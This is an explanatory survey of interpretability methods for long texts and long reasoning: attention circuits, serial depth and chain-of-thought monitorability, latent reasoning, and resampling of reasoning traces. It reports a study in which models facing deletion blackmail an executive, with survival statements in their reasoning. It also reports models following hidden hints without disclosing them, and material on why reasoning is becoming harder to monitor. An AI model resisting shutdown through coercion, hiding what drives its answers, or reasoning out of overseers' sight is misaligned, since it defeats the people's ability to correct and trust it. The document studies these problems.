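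Competition can also change the kind of rule a head follows. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes heads by rules, such as one that makes "English" more likely after a Canadian city and then "speaks". Some heads also have absence rules, which suppress an output, such as one that makes "English" less likely after "Montreal". When promoting and suppressing rules compete for the same head's attention, the result can depend on counts, so a description of such a head has to include what else is in the text and how often it appears.

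### Texts that do not line up

Researchers usually find a circuit by combining results from many prompts, which is easiest if every prompt has the same form. Automatic methods score each connection between components by estimating how much the output would change if the connection carried its value from another prompt. Most then add up each connection's scores across token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this causes two errors. If a connection scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, its scores add up to zero, so it looks less important than one that scores 1 at each. A connection that scores 2 at each of ten positions also looks more important than one that scores 15 at the single position that matters.

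Haklay and colleagues measured both errors in GPT-2 Small on the "Mary and John" task. When they compared rankings with and without cancellation, about 17% of the top 1% of connections differed. When they compared rankings by one method on different samples of the data, only about 4% differed. The test for the second error gave nearly the same figures.

Position-aware edge attribution patching gives each connection a separate score at each position and also scores the links that attention creates between positions. It treats a head's query, key and value inputs separately, so a circuit can show whether a token mattered because the head attended to it or because of what the head copied from it. On the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the resulting circuits matched the model about as well as ordinary circuits did, but with orders of magnitude fewer connections.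 However, the method has to search a larger graph, because each additional token adds another copy of every connection.

Scores for individual positions are hard to combine when prompts differ in length, because the fifth token may be the subject of one sentence and the verb of another. Haklay and colleagues solve this with schemas, which divide each prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both fill the span "Subject", and the method adds up the scores within each span before averaging across prompts. Language models can write the schemas, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on schemas written by people. The prompts still need the same spans in the same order, which is a reasonable requirement for test sentences but one that a collection of contracts or emails may not meet.

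Even prompts that line up perfectly may not use the same mechanism, because models can learn new facts and patterns from the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studies how models look up facts that appear only in the prompt. Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam and Pete loves pie, and then asks what Joe loves. A positional mechanism retrieves the second item because Joe is in the second pair. A lexical mechanism retrieves the item from the pair that contains "Joe". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from "jam" and leads back to it, and it fails if researchers patch the pointer into a text without that word. Models use all three, so a circuit that explains one lookup may not explain another with the same wording.

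Luger and colleagues found an example in ordinary text where two words alone could not explain the attention between them, because it also depended on a much earlier word. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at that position, and the later head responded to the contrast between the two countries. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other African countries they tried, it mostly stayed higher, at a median of 0.27.

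### Attempts at longer texts

The most direct attempt to handle long texts is Rosser and colleagues' Stream, which looks for the few attention links that matter without computing and storing all of them. It divides the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens. For each block of queries, it splits the earlier text into branches and divides each branch in half. It compares a sample from each half, keeps the most promising halves and repeats the process until it reaches single blocks. Memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, and running time grows only slightly faster than that. Rosser and colleagues search for the smallest number of blocks with which the model still produces the same next two tokens.

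Stream removed 90 to 96% of the attention links in Gemma 3 1B, and the model could still retrieve a "needle", a piece of information hidden in a text of up to 20,000 tokens. On reasoning texts of up to 10,000 tokens from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Stream could remove 97 to 99% of the links. In a text of 1,000 tokens, comparing the links kept in a successful and an unsuccessful run revealed two routes by which the needle reached the output.

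Matching the first two output tokens is weak evidence that pruning preserved a model's behaviour, although Rosser and colleagues found that the rest of the output usually matched too when those two did. When they fixed the level of pruning in advance, the model began to fail at retrieving needles near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens. Later positions have more earlier blocks to attend to, so keeping a fixed number of blocks discards a larger share of them. Stream also leaves out the MLP layers and does not establish causation. It shows where the model attended but not which features caused the attention, so the feature pairs behind each remaining link still need to be explained.

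*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) treats attention patterns as images. The patterns come from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, as they complete Java programs. The researchers trained an autoencoder to fill in hidden parts of these patterns. From the patterns alone, they could predict whether a completion would be correct with 55 to 70% accuracy, depending on the task. Switching off selected heads raised the models' own accuracy by up to 13.6%, but switching off too many made performance collapse.

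The method handles many attention patterns well, up to 1,920 per forward pass in the largest model, but not long ones. Katzy and colleagues cut every text to 256 tokens. Their autoencoder divides each pattern into squares of 32 by 32 tokens, and at that length 36 squares lie on or below the diagonal. A text of 10,000 tokens would need about 49,000 such squares for each head.

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) also applied attribution graphs to more realistic prompts, in which Meta's Llama 3 8B answers questions from documents that a search system has added. To keep the graphs manageable, they combined all the features at each token. They compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three sets of questions. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and spread influence over more tokens than graphs for wrong answers. Detecting wrong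 answers with a classifier that used the graphs was 11.5% more accurate on average than asking the model to judge its own answers.

Guo and colleagues then changed the model's attention directly. In early layers they strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the documents, and in later layers they strengthened attention between the question and the answer. Accuracy on 667 questions with both helpful and distracting documents rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. They had found the pattern on these same questions, so the gain might be smaller on others. The graphs can help detect and correct errors, but they freeze attention and merge features, so they cannot explain why the model attended to a particular distracting passage.

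### Whether attention is sparse enough

The results from Stream suggest that most attention links contribute little to a given output. But removing a large percentage of them does not by itself stop the number of links from growing with the square of the text's length. A text of 20,000 tokens has about 200 million pairs per head, so removing 96% still leaves about 8 million. The remaining links grow only in proportion to the text's length if each position needs a fixed number of earlier positions, but still grow with its square if each needs a fixed percentage of them. Rosser and colleagues also had to leave attention in the first three layers unpruned to avoid damaging the model.

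Research on making models faster has covered longer texts. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025) tests methods that skip attention links without retraining the model, using models with up to 72 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The most aggressive setting keeps a twentieth of the links, which would still leave about 400 million per head at 128,000 tokens.

Training can make attention much sparser. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further with a penalty on every attention link, while requiring them to predict text almost as well as before. GPT-2 then used 0.22% of its links, far less than one per position in the average head. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model used 0.44%. Prediction error rose only slightly in both models.

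The sparser models were much easier to explain. On a task that required copying a letter from an earlier sequence, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparser GPT-2's behaviour, compared with 61 in the original model. In attribution graphs, an average edge depended on about a sixteenth as many query–key pairs, and working out which heads carried the edges in a graph took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

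This shows that a model can work without most of its attention links, but the original model may still use them, so an explanation of the sparse model may not apply to the original. Draye and colleagues also trained on short texts, with sequences of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo.

Some current models limit how many earlier tokens each position attends to. If a layer selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each position, a text of a million tokens has about 2 billion links per head instead of 500 billion, and doubling the text only doubles the number of links. But the selection is itself a computation that can determine the model's answer. Explaining why a token was selected means comparing it with all the tokens the model could have selected instead.

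## How serial computation is divided between layers and written reasoning

A longer text gives a model more positions to draw information from, but it doesn't add layers for processing that information. Serial depth, the number of computational steps that must happen one after another, matters when each step of a problem needs the result of the previous one. A model can take these steps inside a forward pass, or it can write intermediate results as text and continue from there. The more steps it takes inside the pass, the more researchers have to recover from activations.

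### Up through the layers and back through the text

Within a forward pass, information moves up the layers and forward along the text but never down, so a late layer's result can reach an early layer only as a written token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, concluded from this that a long enough serial computation must pass through the chain of thought. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made the argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

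A model with 80 layers that writes 10,000 reasoning tokens can take up to 80 × 10,000 = 800,000 layer steps in sequence. Between one written token and the next, a chain of dependent steps can be at most about 80 layers long, however many positions it crosses, because each move to a later position takes a layer. Real chains are probably shorter, because in tests by Csordás and colleagues, layers in the second half of the model depended little on one another.

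A written token can also carry far less information than the residual stream. A choice among 50,000 tokens carries at most about 16 bits, while a residual stream of 8,000 16-bit numbers holds 128,000 bits. Higher layers can still attend to what earlier positions have stored, so only the results that lower layers need must go through the text.

### Tracking a ball under five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then those in 2 and 3, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 4. A model that writes the ball's place after each swap produces 3, 2, 5, 5. Each number depends only on the ball's previous place and the current swap, so the model can handle a list of any length by repeating one short computation.

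A model that has to answer immediately must process the whole list of swaps in its layers. If it needs one layer per swap, 80 layers are enough for 80 swaps. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps before the ball's place is known. Together, the first two swaps move the contents of place 1 to place 2, those of 2 to 3 and those of 3 to 1. The last two exchange the contents of 1 and 4, and of 2 and 5. The first pair therefore moves the ball from 1 to 2, and the second moves it from 2 to 5. The model can combine both pairs at the same time, so each round halves the number of moves left to combine. Four swaps take two rounds, 1,024 take ten and about a million take 20.

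The theorems about transformers cover the case where the list grows without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, so any fixed number of rounds eventually becomes too few. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) builds on earlier results showing that, without a chain of thought, such a model can solve only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ if its numbers have finite precision and its embedding size grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$. $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates. Barrington's theorem, from the 1980s, implies that tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects lies outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$ unless $\mathrm{TC}^0$ equals another class, $\mathrm{NC}^1$, which complexity theorists widely doubt.

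The paper then proves a tighter limit for models whose numbers have a constant number of bits. They can solve only problems in $\mathrm{AC}^0$, which has no majority gates and cannot determine whether a count is odd or even. This proves, without any conjecture, that these models cannot solve the cups problem. If every swap exchanges either places 1 and 2 or places 4 and 5, a ball that starts in place 1 ends there exactly when the number of swaps of places 1 and 2 is even.

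The limits on what fixed-depth transformers can compute depend on the assumed precision, which summaries sometimes leave unclear. In their survey *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) credit Merrill and Sabharwal with showing that these transformers cannot compute parity (odd or even) or decide whether a graph is connected. But $\mathrm{TC}^0$ circuits can compute parity, so only the constant-bit assumption excludes it. The claim about graphs depends on a conjecture similar to the one about rearrangements.

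Written steps remove this limit, because a fixed-depth transformer with constant precision and embeddings of size $O(\log n)$ can use $T$ of them to solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with $T$ gates can. Roughly, the model writes the value of one gate per token and uses attention to look up the earlier values it needs. The number of steps has to grow with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal found that a number logarithmic in the input length adds little, while a number proportional to the input length is enough for tasks like the cups, given a slightly generalised form of normalisation.

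These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. They also reveal little about what a particular model can do on inputs of a particular length. For example, twenty rounds fit easily into 80 layers, so a model that deep could in principle track a million swaps without writing anything. Other tasks have no known shortcut of this kind. One example, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot do this in general. In the experiments in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers*, written steps greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations, repeatedly squaring a number and evaluating circuits, especially in models with few layers.

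### When the text can replace part of the explanation

If a model writes down the ball's place after each swap, researchers can read its running state. They can treat each written place as an intermediate variable and only have to explain how one forward pass gets from a place and a swap to the next place. For 10,000 swaps, that might mean explaining one circuit used 10,000 times instead of a chain of 800,000 layer steps. Researchers have found parts of such circuits. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", which attend to tokens the model has just generated and carry the interim result forward, for instance from "Step 4" to "Step 5".

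The saving depends on later passes using what the model wrote. A model could write 3, 2, 5, 5 while its layers combined the swaps in pairs and reached the final 5 separately. Every written number would be right, but changing the 2 to a 4 wouldn't affect the answer. The text would then be behaviourally faithful but not mechanistically faithful, and the computation that produced the answer would still be in the layers. Researchers need experiments to find out which written sentences a model relies on.

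### Several steps inside one forward pass

In the Dallas circuit, Claude works out "Texas" without writing it. Much of the research that Pan and colleagues review concerns similar questions, in which the model has to find an intermediate entity before it can look up the answer. Biran and colleagues found that early layers identify the entity and later layers use it, and that many failures occurred because the model identified the entity too late. When they copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and reran the computation, some wrong answers became right. The copying gave the model a route from later layers back to earlier ones, which a transformer lacks, so the corrected answers are good evidence that depth, not missing knowledge, had caused those failures.

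Longer chains of serial steps take up more layers. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through trees and worked out its method. The model started from the goal and climbed one level per layer, using other token positions as working memory for parts of the path. When the path was too long for its layers, it fell back on a rule that looked one step ahead. An explanation of that model has to describe both methods and the path length beyond which the first no longer works.

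Models seem to have difficulty learning long chains of unwritten reasoning. According to one study in the survey, the data needed to learn $k$ steps of latent reasoning grows exponentially with $k$, although starting with easier examples considerably reduces the amount required. Models also skip steps when they can. In experiments that removed direct associations between the subject of a question and its answer, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. A correct answer to a three-step question is therefore weak evidence that the model carried out three steps inside its layers.

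A model trained to write long chains of thought appears to use about as much of its depth for each token as the base model it came from. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* that the layers most important for mathematics are largely fixed after pretraining.

### Measuring the depth between readable points

The number of layers is a crude measure of serial computation because designers define layers differently and some layers involve longer computations than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of such operations between readable points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Without the size limit, a gigantic lookup table could replace any network with a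 very shallow circuit.

They illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a nonlinear function, which takes two steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds of pairs and applies the function again, which takes four. The output multiplies and adds, which takes three, so the depth is at most

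$$2 + 4 + 3 = 9 .$$

For Google's Gemma 3 models, with input and output tokens treated as readable, the upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. The bound for the largest is $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20 operations, even though it quadruples the number of attention pairs. A long context therefore makes the computation much wider but only slightly deeper. These bounds are not counts of reasoning steps, since a single lookup may take hundreds of operations.

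The bound on a model's depth can depend heavily on which intermediate states count as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises it over several passes, whereas an ordinary model writes one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at up to 608,016 operations if its intermediate states are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the bound is 23,571 operations, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 bound. The figures for both models use a text length of 256,000 tokens.

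*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a rule for deciding before training begins whether an intermediate output counts as readable. It does if pretraining gave it the meaning of ordinary text, code or similar material and nobody has since turned it into a code for something else. A written word therefore counts as readable, but the sum of several candidate words' embeddings does not, because nothing in ordinary text corresponds to it. Across open-weight models, opaque serial depth measured this way correlates strongly with the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

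The rule deliberately ignores most of what happens after pretraining. A chain of thought counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has made it illegible. A low figure therefore limits how long a hidden chain of computation can be, but does not guarantee that people can understand the text before and after it.

### Designs that loop or reason without text

The simplest way to add depth is to run some layers more than once, as GLM-5.4 does. This adds no new weights for researchers to label, but a component may do different things on its first and second runs, and an explanation has to cover both.

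A recurrent layer updates a stored state at every token, so an unreadable chain can take up to $T$ steps along the text as well as $L$ steps up the layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give its depth as $O((L+T)\log D)$, where $D$ is the width of the activations, compared with $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ for an ordinary transformer. The recurrent formula can overstate the depth of newer designs. If each update is a linear function of the old state, the model can combine the updates in pairs, like the swaps, and the depth grows with $\log T$ instead of $T$.

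Latent chains of thought add the most to the serial computation a model can do without readable text. In these designs, the model feeds the final hidden state of one pass into the first layer of the next, with no token in between. Unreadable computation can therefore continue from one pass to the next, so 100 such passes through 80 layers allow 8,000 serial layer steps without any text. Sheffield and colleagues are especially concerned about "full-bandwidth transformers", which could keep passing unreadable states forward throughout a context window. The depth would matter less if people could decode these states, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether they can.

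In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny that the model uses recurrence. According to Mills (2026) in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputes the report and says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though not by design. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra's layers may contain somewhat longer chains of steps than GPT-4's did, but far shorter than the thousands of steps that latent reasoning would allow.

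### More reasoning at a similar depth

Depth limits how much serial computation a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but models can do more within that limit as they improve. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of how well models solve mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest problems any previously tested model could solve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats such results as part of a broader weakening of the properties that make models easy to oversee. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of these properties are weakening faster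 than they expected.

This is more than a sixfold increase in student time, while Pachocki's figure implies at most a twofold increase in depth over GPT-4. The two numbers measure different things and have different baselines, but they suggest that greater depth doesn't fully explain the increase. A model can also work on several parts of a problem in parallel, recall a result that a student would have to derive, or combine steps as in the fast method for the cups.

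Research at OpenAI suggests that ordinary improvements in pretraining are one reason models can do more reasoning without writing it down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base models have lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Some architectural changes also helped. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gives more evidence for the link with perplexity and argues that looping can add to the effect. Since every developer tries to lower perplexity, steps that models used to write down may move into the layers even if nobody changes the architecture.

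That would make single forward passes harder to explain. An attribution graph for the Dallas prompt has to recover one unwritten intermediate result, while a graph for a 40-minute competition problem might have to recover dozens. The model might compute some of these in parallel and combine them only near the end, because the limit on serial depth restricts the length of each chain of computation but not the number of chains.

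Models still tend to write out their reasoning on long tasks. GPT-6 Astra's outputs on benchmark tasks are long, which makes it unlikely that the model does most of its work in a single forward pass. For such tasks, researchers need to explain what the layers compute and also trace how a long text influences the answer.

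## Tracing causes through thousands of generated tokens

Written reasoning gives researchers intermediate results to read, but the model generates each token in a separate forward pass. An attribution graph covers the choice of only one token, so if an answer follows 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the reasoning alone has 10,000 graphs.

### One graph per token

The graph for the answer may reveal very little. If the reasoning already ends with "so the number has 19 bits", the pass that writes the final "19" can copy it, and its graph will mostly show the copying. In an example from *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a small Gemma 4 model counted letters in a sequence of 20. While the model reasoned, its attention moved from letter to letter, then went through the sequence again as it rechecked. Attention at the final answer reflected only the last step of this process.

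Explaining every forward pass by hand would take too long. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. At two hours a token, 10,000 tokens would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

Much of that work consisted of reading features, grouping them and naming the groups. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated these steps. The system calculates which input tokens activated each feature and which output tokens the feature promoted, then groups features with similar profiles. Language models propose descriptions of each group and score them. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the system recovered the Dallas circuit without human labelling. Silencing a group it had labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. When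 a language model scored the descriptions, the system's descriptions of what activated each group did about as well as an expert's, and its descriptions of the groups' effects on the output did better.

Automation replaces hours of reading with computing time, which can also be substantial. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100 chip. At that rate, 10,000 graphs would take one chip about 140 days.

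Even in a full set of labelled graphs, no graph would connect to another. The software draws each token at random from the output probabilities, and the gradients used to build attribution graphs cannot pass through that draw. A slightly stronger feature might raise the probability of "convert" from 0.30 to 0.31, but the token drawn usually stays the same, and if it does change, it jumps to a different word. In the graph for a later token, the words already written are therefore fixed inputs, like the prompt. To find out why the model wrote one of those words, a researcher has to start again with the graph for the pass that produced it.

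Random draws also change what there is to explain. A second run on the same prompt can produce different reasoning and a different answer. For a prompt $x$, the probability of an answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_y P(a \mid x, y) \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) ,$$

where $y$ runs over every reasoning text the model could write and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of just 100 tokens, so nobody can calculate this sum directly. If a model solves a problem in 60% of its runs, the graphs for one successful run explain a single text in the sum and not why the other 40% of runs fail.

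### Resampling from a sentence

Researchers can still estimate the sum by sampling, and they can measure how one sentence changes it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) test a sentence $S_i$ as follows:

1. They cut the reasoning just before $S_i$ and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation starts with a new sentence $T_i$ and ends with an answer.
2. They cut the reasoning just after $S_i$ and generate another 100 continuations.
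3. From the first set, they discard continuations in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$, because these do not show what happens without it.
4. They compare the answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)} .$$

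Suppose the model answers "19" in 40% of continuations without the sentence and 80% with it, and answers "20" in the rest. The sentence's importance is then $0.4 \log 0.5 + 0.6 \log 3 \approx 0.38$.

Resampling avoids the errors of a replacement model. An ordinary transformer computes its activations from the text so far, so every continuation of the same text starts from the same internal state. Resampling therefore measures the total effect of writing a sentence, through all layers and all later tokens, apart from sampling noise.

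Bogdan and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten maths problems that it solved in 25 to 75% of attempts, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as a decision to recheck something, had the largest effects. Calculations had smaller effects, although they made up about a third of all sentences. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed a similar pattern.

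An older test ranks calculations as most important instead. It interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer. The two results are compatible because a calculation can be necessary for the answer and still be almost inevitable once the plan is set.

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated that five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20 bits. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal first. The forced-answer test did not detect this change because the model had not yet done the conversion.

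At this level of detail, an average text of 4,208 tokens requires about 14,400 continuations. If these are half as long as the original on average, the model has to generate 30 million tokens. This number grows with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more sentences to test and longer continuations. An output of 78,000 tokens, Claude Fable 5.1's average on benchmark tasks, would require about 10 billion tokens.

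*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) introduces AttriCoT, an approximation that needs less computation. By default, it leaves out one part of the original text at a time and fits linear equations for how the probability of each later part changes. On four reasoning models and five datasets, its scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of the alternatives tested. However, leaving out a sentence can create a text that the model would never have written. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, which instead follows influence back through the generated tokens for a limited number of steps. Memory can also limit attribution. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) capped the length at 16,384 tokens and excluded any text that exhausted the memory during attribution.

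### Heads that pick out important sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the model for signs of which sentences matter. For each attention head, they averaged the attention between every pair of sentences and calculated how much each sentence received from those at least four sentences later. Most heads spread this attention widely, but some, which they call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences. Receiver heads attended most to planning, doubting and checking sentences, and very little to calculations.

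How strongly each head concentrated its attention was fairly consistent across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other. The attention a sentence received from receiver heads had a correlation of only 0.22 with its causal effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. A sentence's position in the text also affects how much attention it receives.

Ablation gave modest evidence that receiver heads play a special role. The intact model solved 64% of a set of problems. Removing the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in total, reduced this to 28%, while removing 512 mostly other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37%. With only 256 heads removed, the model solved 49% and 53% respectively, too close to show a difference. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used receiver heads to find important sentences in a smaller R1 model, and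 many of these were again about planning or self-reflection.

To trace links between particular sentences, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. In the base-16 problem, this linked the decision to recheck the 20-bit answer with both the sentence where the model noticed a discrepancy with 19 and the later explanation that leading zeros do not count. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average). Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures direct effects while resampling also includes effects through other sentences. Blocking attention also puts the model in an unnatural state.

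### Ideas that return and influences that spread

A model can leave out a sentence and then express the same idea a few sentences later, much as later layers can make up for a missing attention head. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples again from wherever the idea reappears. A sentence's resilience is the number of attempts needed before its idea stops reappearing. The paper then calculates the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

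One experiment applied the method to a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. The experiment used 20 texts ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, with 100 continuations generated per sentence. Ordinary resampling gave all kinds of sentence similar importance. The adapted version showed that plans mattered more, while statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect, with importance scores of about 0.001 to 0.003. These statements were also the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts.

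This is evidence that writing about survival did not cause the blackmail, but the model could still have an internal goal of survival that affects its behavior whether or not it writes about that goal. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect such a mismatch between the text and the model's internal representations.

They also compared resampling with the common practice of inserting handwritten sentences. Handwritten doubts or ethical concerns hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely. Tests that insert handwritten text may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its written reasoning.

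Some influences are spread across many sentences of a model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they selected a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They put the first few sentences of that text after a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with more and more of the text, and the share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually. The hint had influenced many small decisions, including whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

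Small effects like these are hard to measure one sentence at a time. With 100 continuations on each side and answers split about evenly, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. For a 3-point effect to be twice the standard error, each side would need about 2,200 continuations.

One solution is to pool similar sentences from many texts. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, which they asked whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name. They generated 500 reasoning texts for each version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence and grouped sentences by meaning. Sentences that called a candidate overqualified, for example, made an interview less likely. The model almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, but a regression suggested that differences in which sentences it wrote accounted for 77.5% of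 the combined effect of ethnicity and gender on its decisions.

### Opening the layers at each reasoning step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether attribution graphs can reveal mistakes in reasoning. They replaced every MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder and built one graph per reasoning step, at the step's last token. They then trained a classifier to predict whether each step was correct from statistics of its graph, such as the number of active features and the density of connections.

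The table gives the probability, in per cent, that the classifier rated a randomly chosen incorrect step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50.

| Test problems | Trained on the same task | Best method without graphs | Trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 75.9 | 58.8 | 61.6 (arithmetic), 45.8 (school maths) |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 69.6 (logic), 55.1 (school maths) |
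| School maths | 70.2 | 62.6 | 57.0 (arithmetic), 44.4 (logic) |

The graphs contain information about errors, but the patterns differ between tasks. A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as the single-task classifiers on arithmetic and school maths, but worse on logic. A user would therefore need examples of the kind of error they want to detect.

Even the classifier with the best result would produce many false alarms because errors are rare. About 12 in every 1,000 arithmetic steps were wrong, and a classifier set to catch 95% of these would also flag about 370 correct steps. On school maths, it would flag 80% of the correct steps.

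It is also hard to tell from the statistics why a step went wrong, so Zhao and colleagues examined individual features in a few cases. Given the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The graph contained an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. This is good evidence that the feature contributed to the error, though Zhao and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They think the method requires too much computation for everyday checking, and they deliberately avoided models whose reasoning involves search and backtracking.

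Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, reduced the computation needed by tracing only a few tokens per sentence. They choose tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different choice would have changed the sentence or what followed. They then compare the relationships between the resulting circuits with those between the written sentences, and treat a large mismatch as a sign that the text does not reflect the model's actual reasoning. The method was 69 to 78% accurate on four datasets and traced 62 to 69% fewer tokens than Zhao and colleagues' method, which ran out of memory on two of the datasets. People assigned the correct labels by applying set criteria to the reasoning texts, so the accuracy figures do not measure how often the method is right about the model's internal process.

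Other researchers look for internal directions that control a type of reasoning step wherever it occurs. Hu and colleagues review studies in which probes on certain layers could detect whether a model's answer was correct, and this information was closely related to whether the model reconsidered. Ward and colleagues found that a direction associated with backtracking exists in base models before any training on reasoning. If a single mechanism produces most decisions to reconsider, researchers can explain many sentences at once instead of drawing a new graph for each.

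### Combining the two levels

Resampling shows that sentence 13 in the base-16 problem changed the outcome, but not what in the layers made the model convert the number at that point, or why it did so in only some runs. Graphs for the first few words of the sentence might show this. One compromise is to use resampling to find the sentences that matter and analyze the layers only at those sentences. This suits a text with a few clear turning points, but not the hinted questions, where the influence was spread over the whole text.

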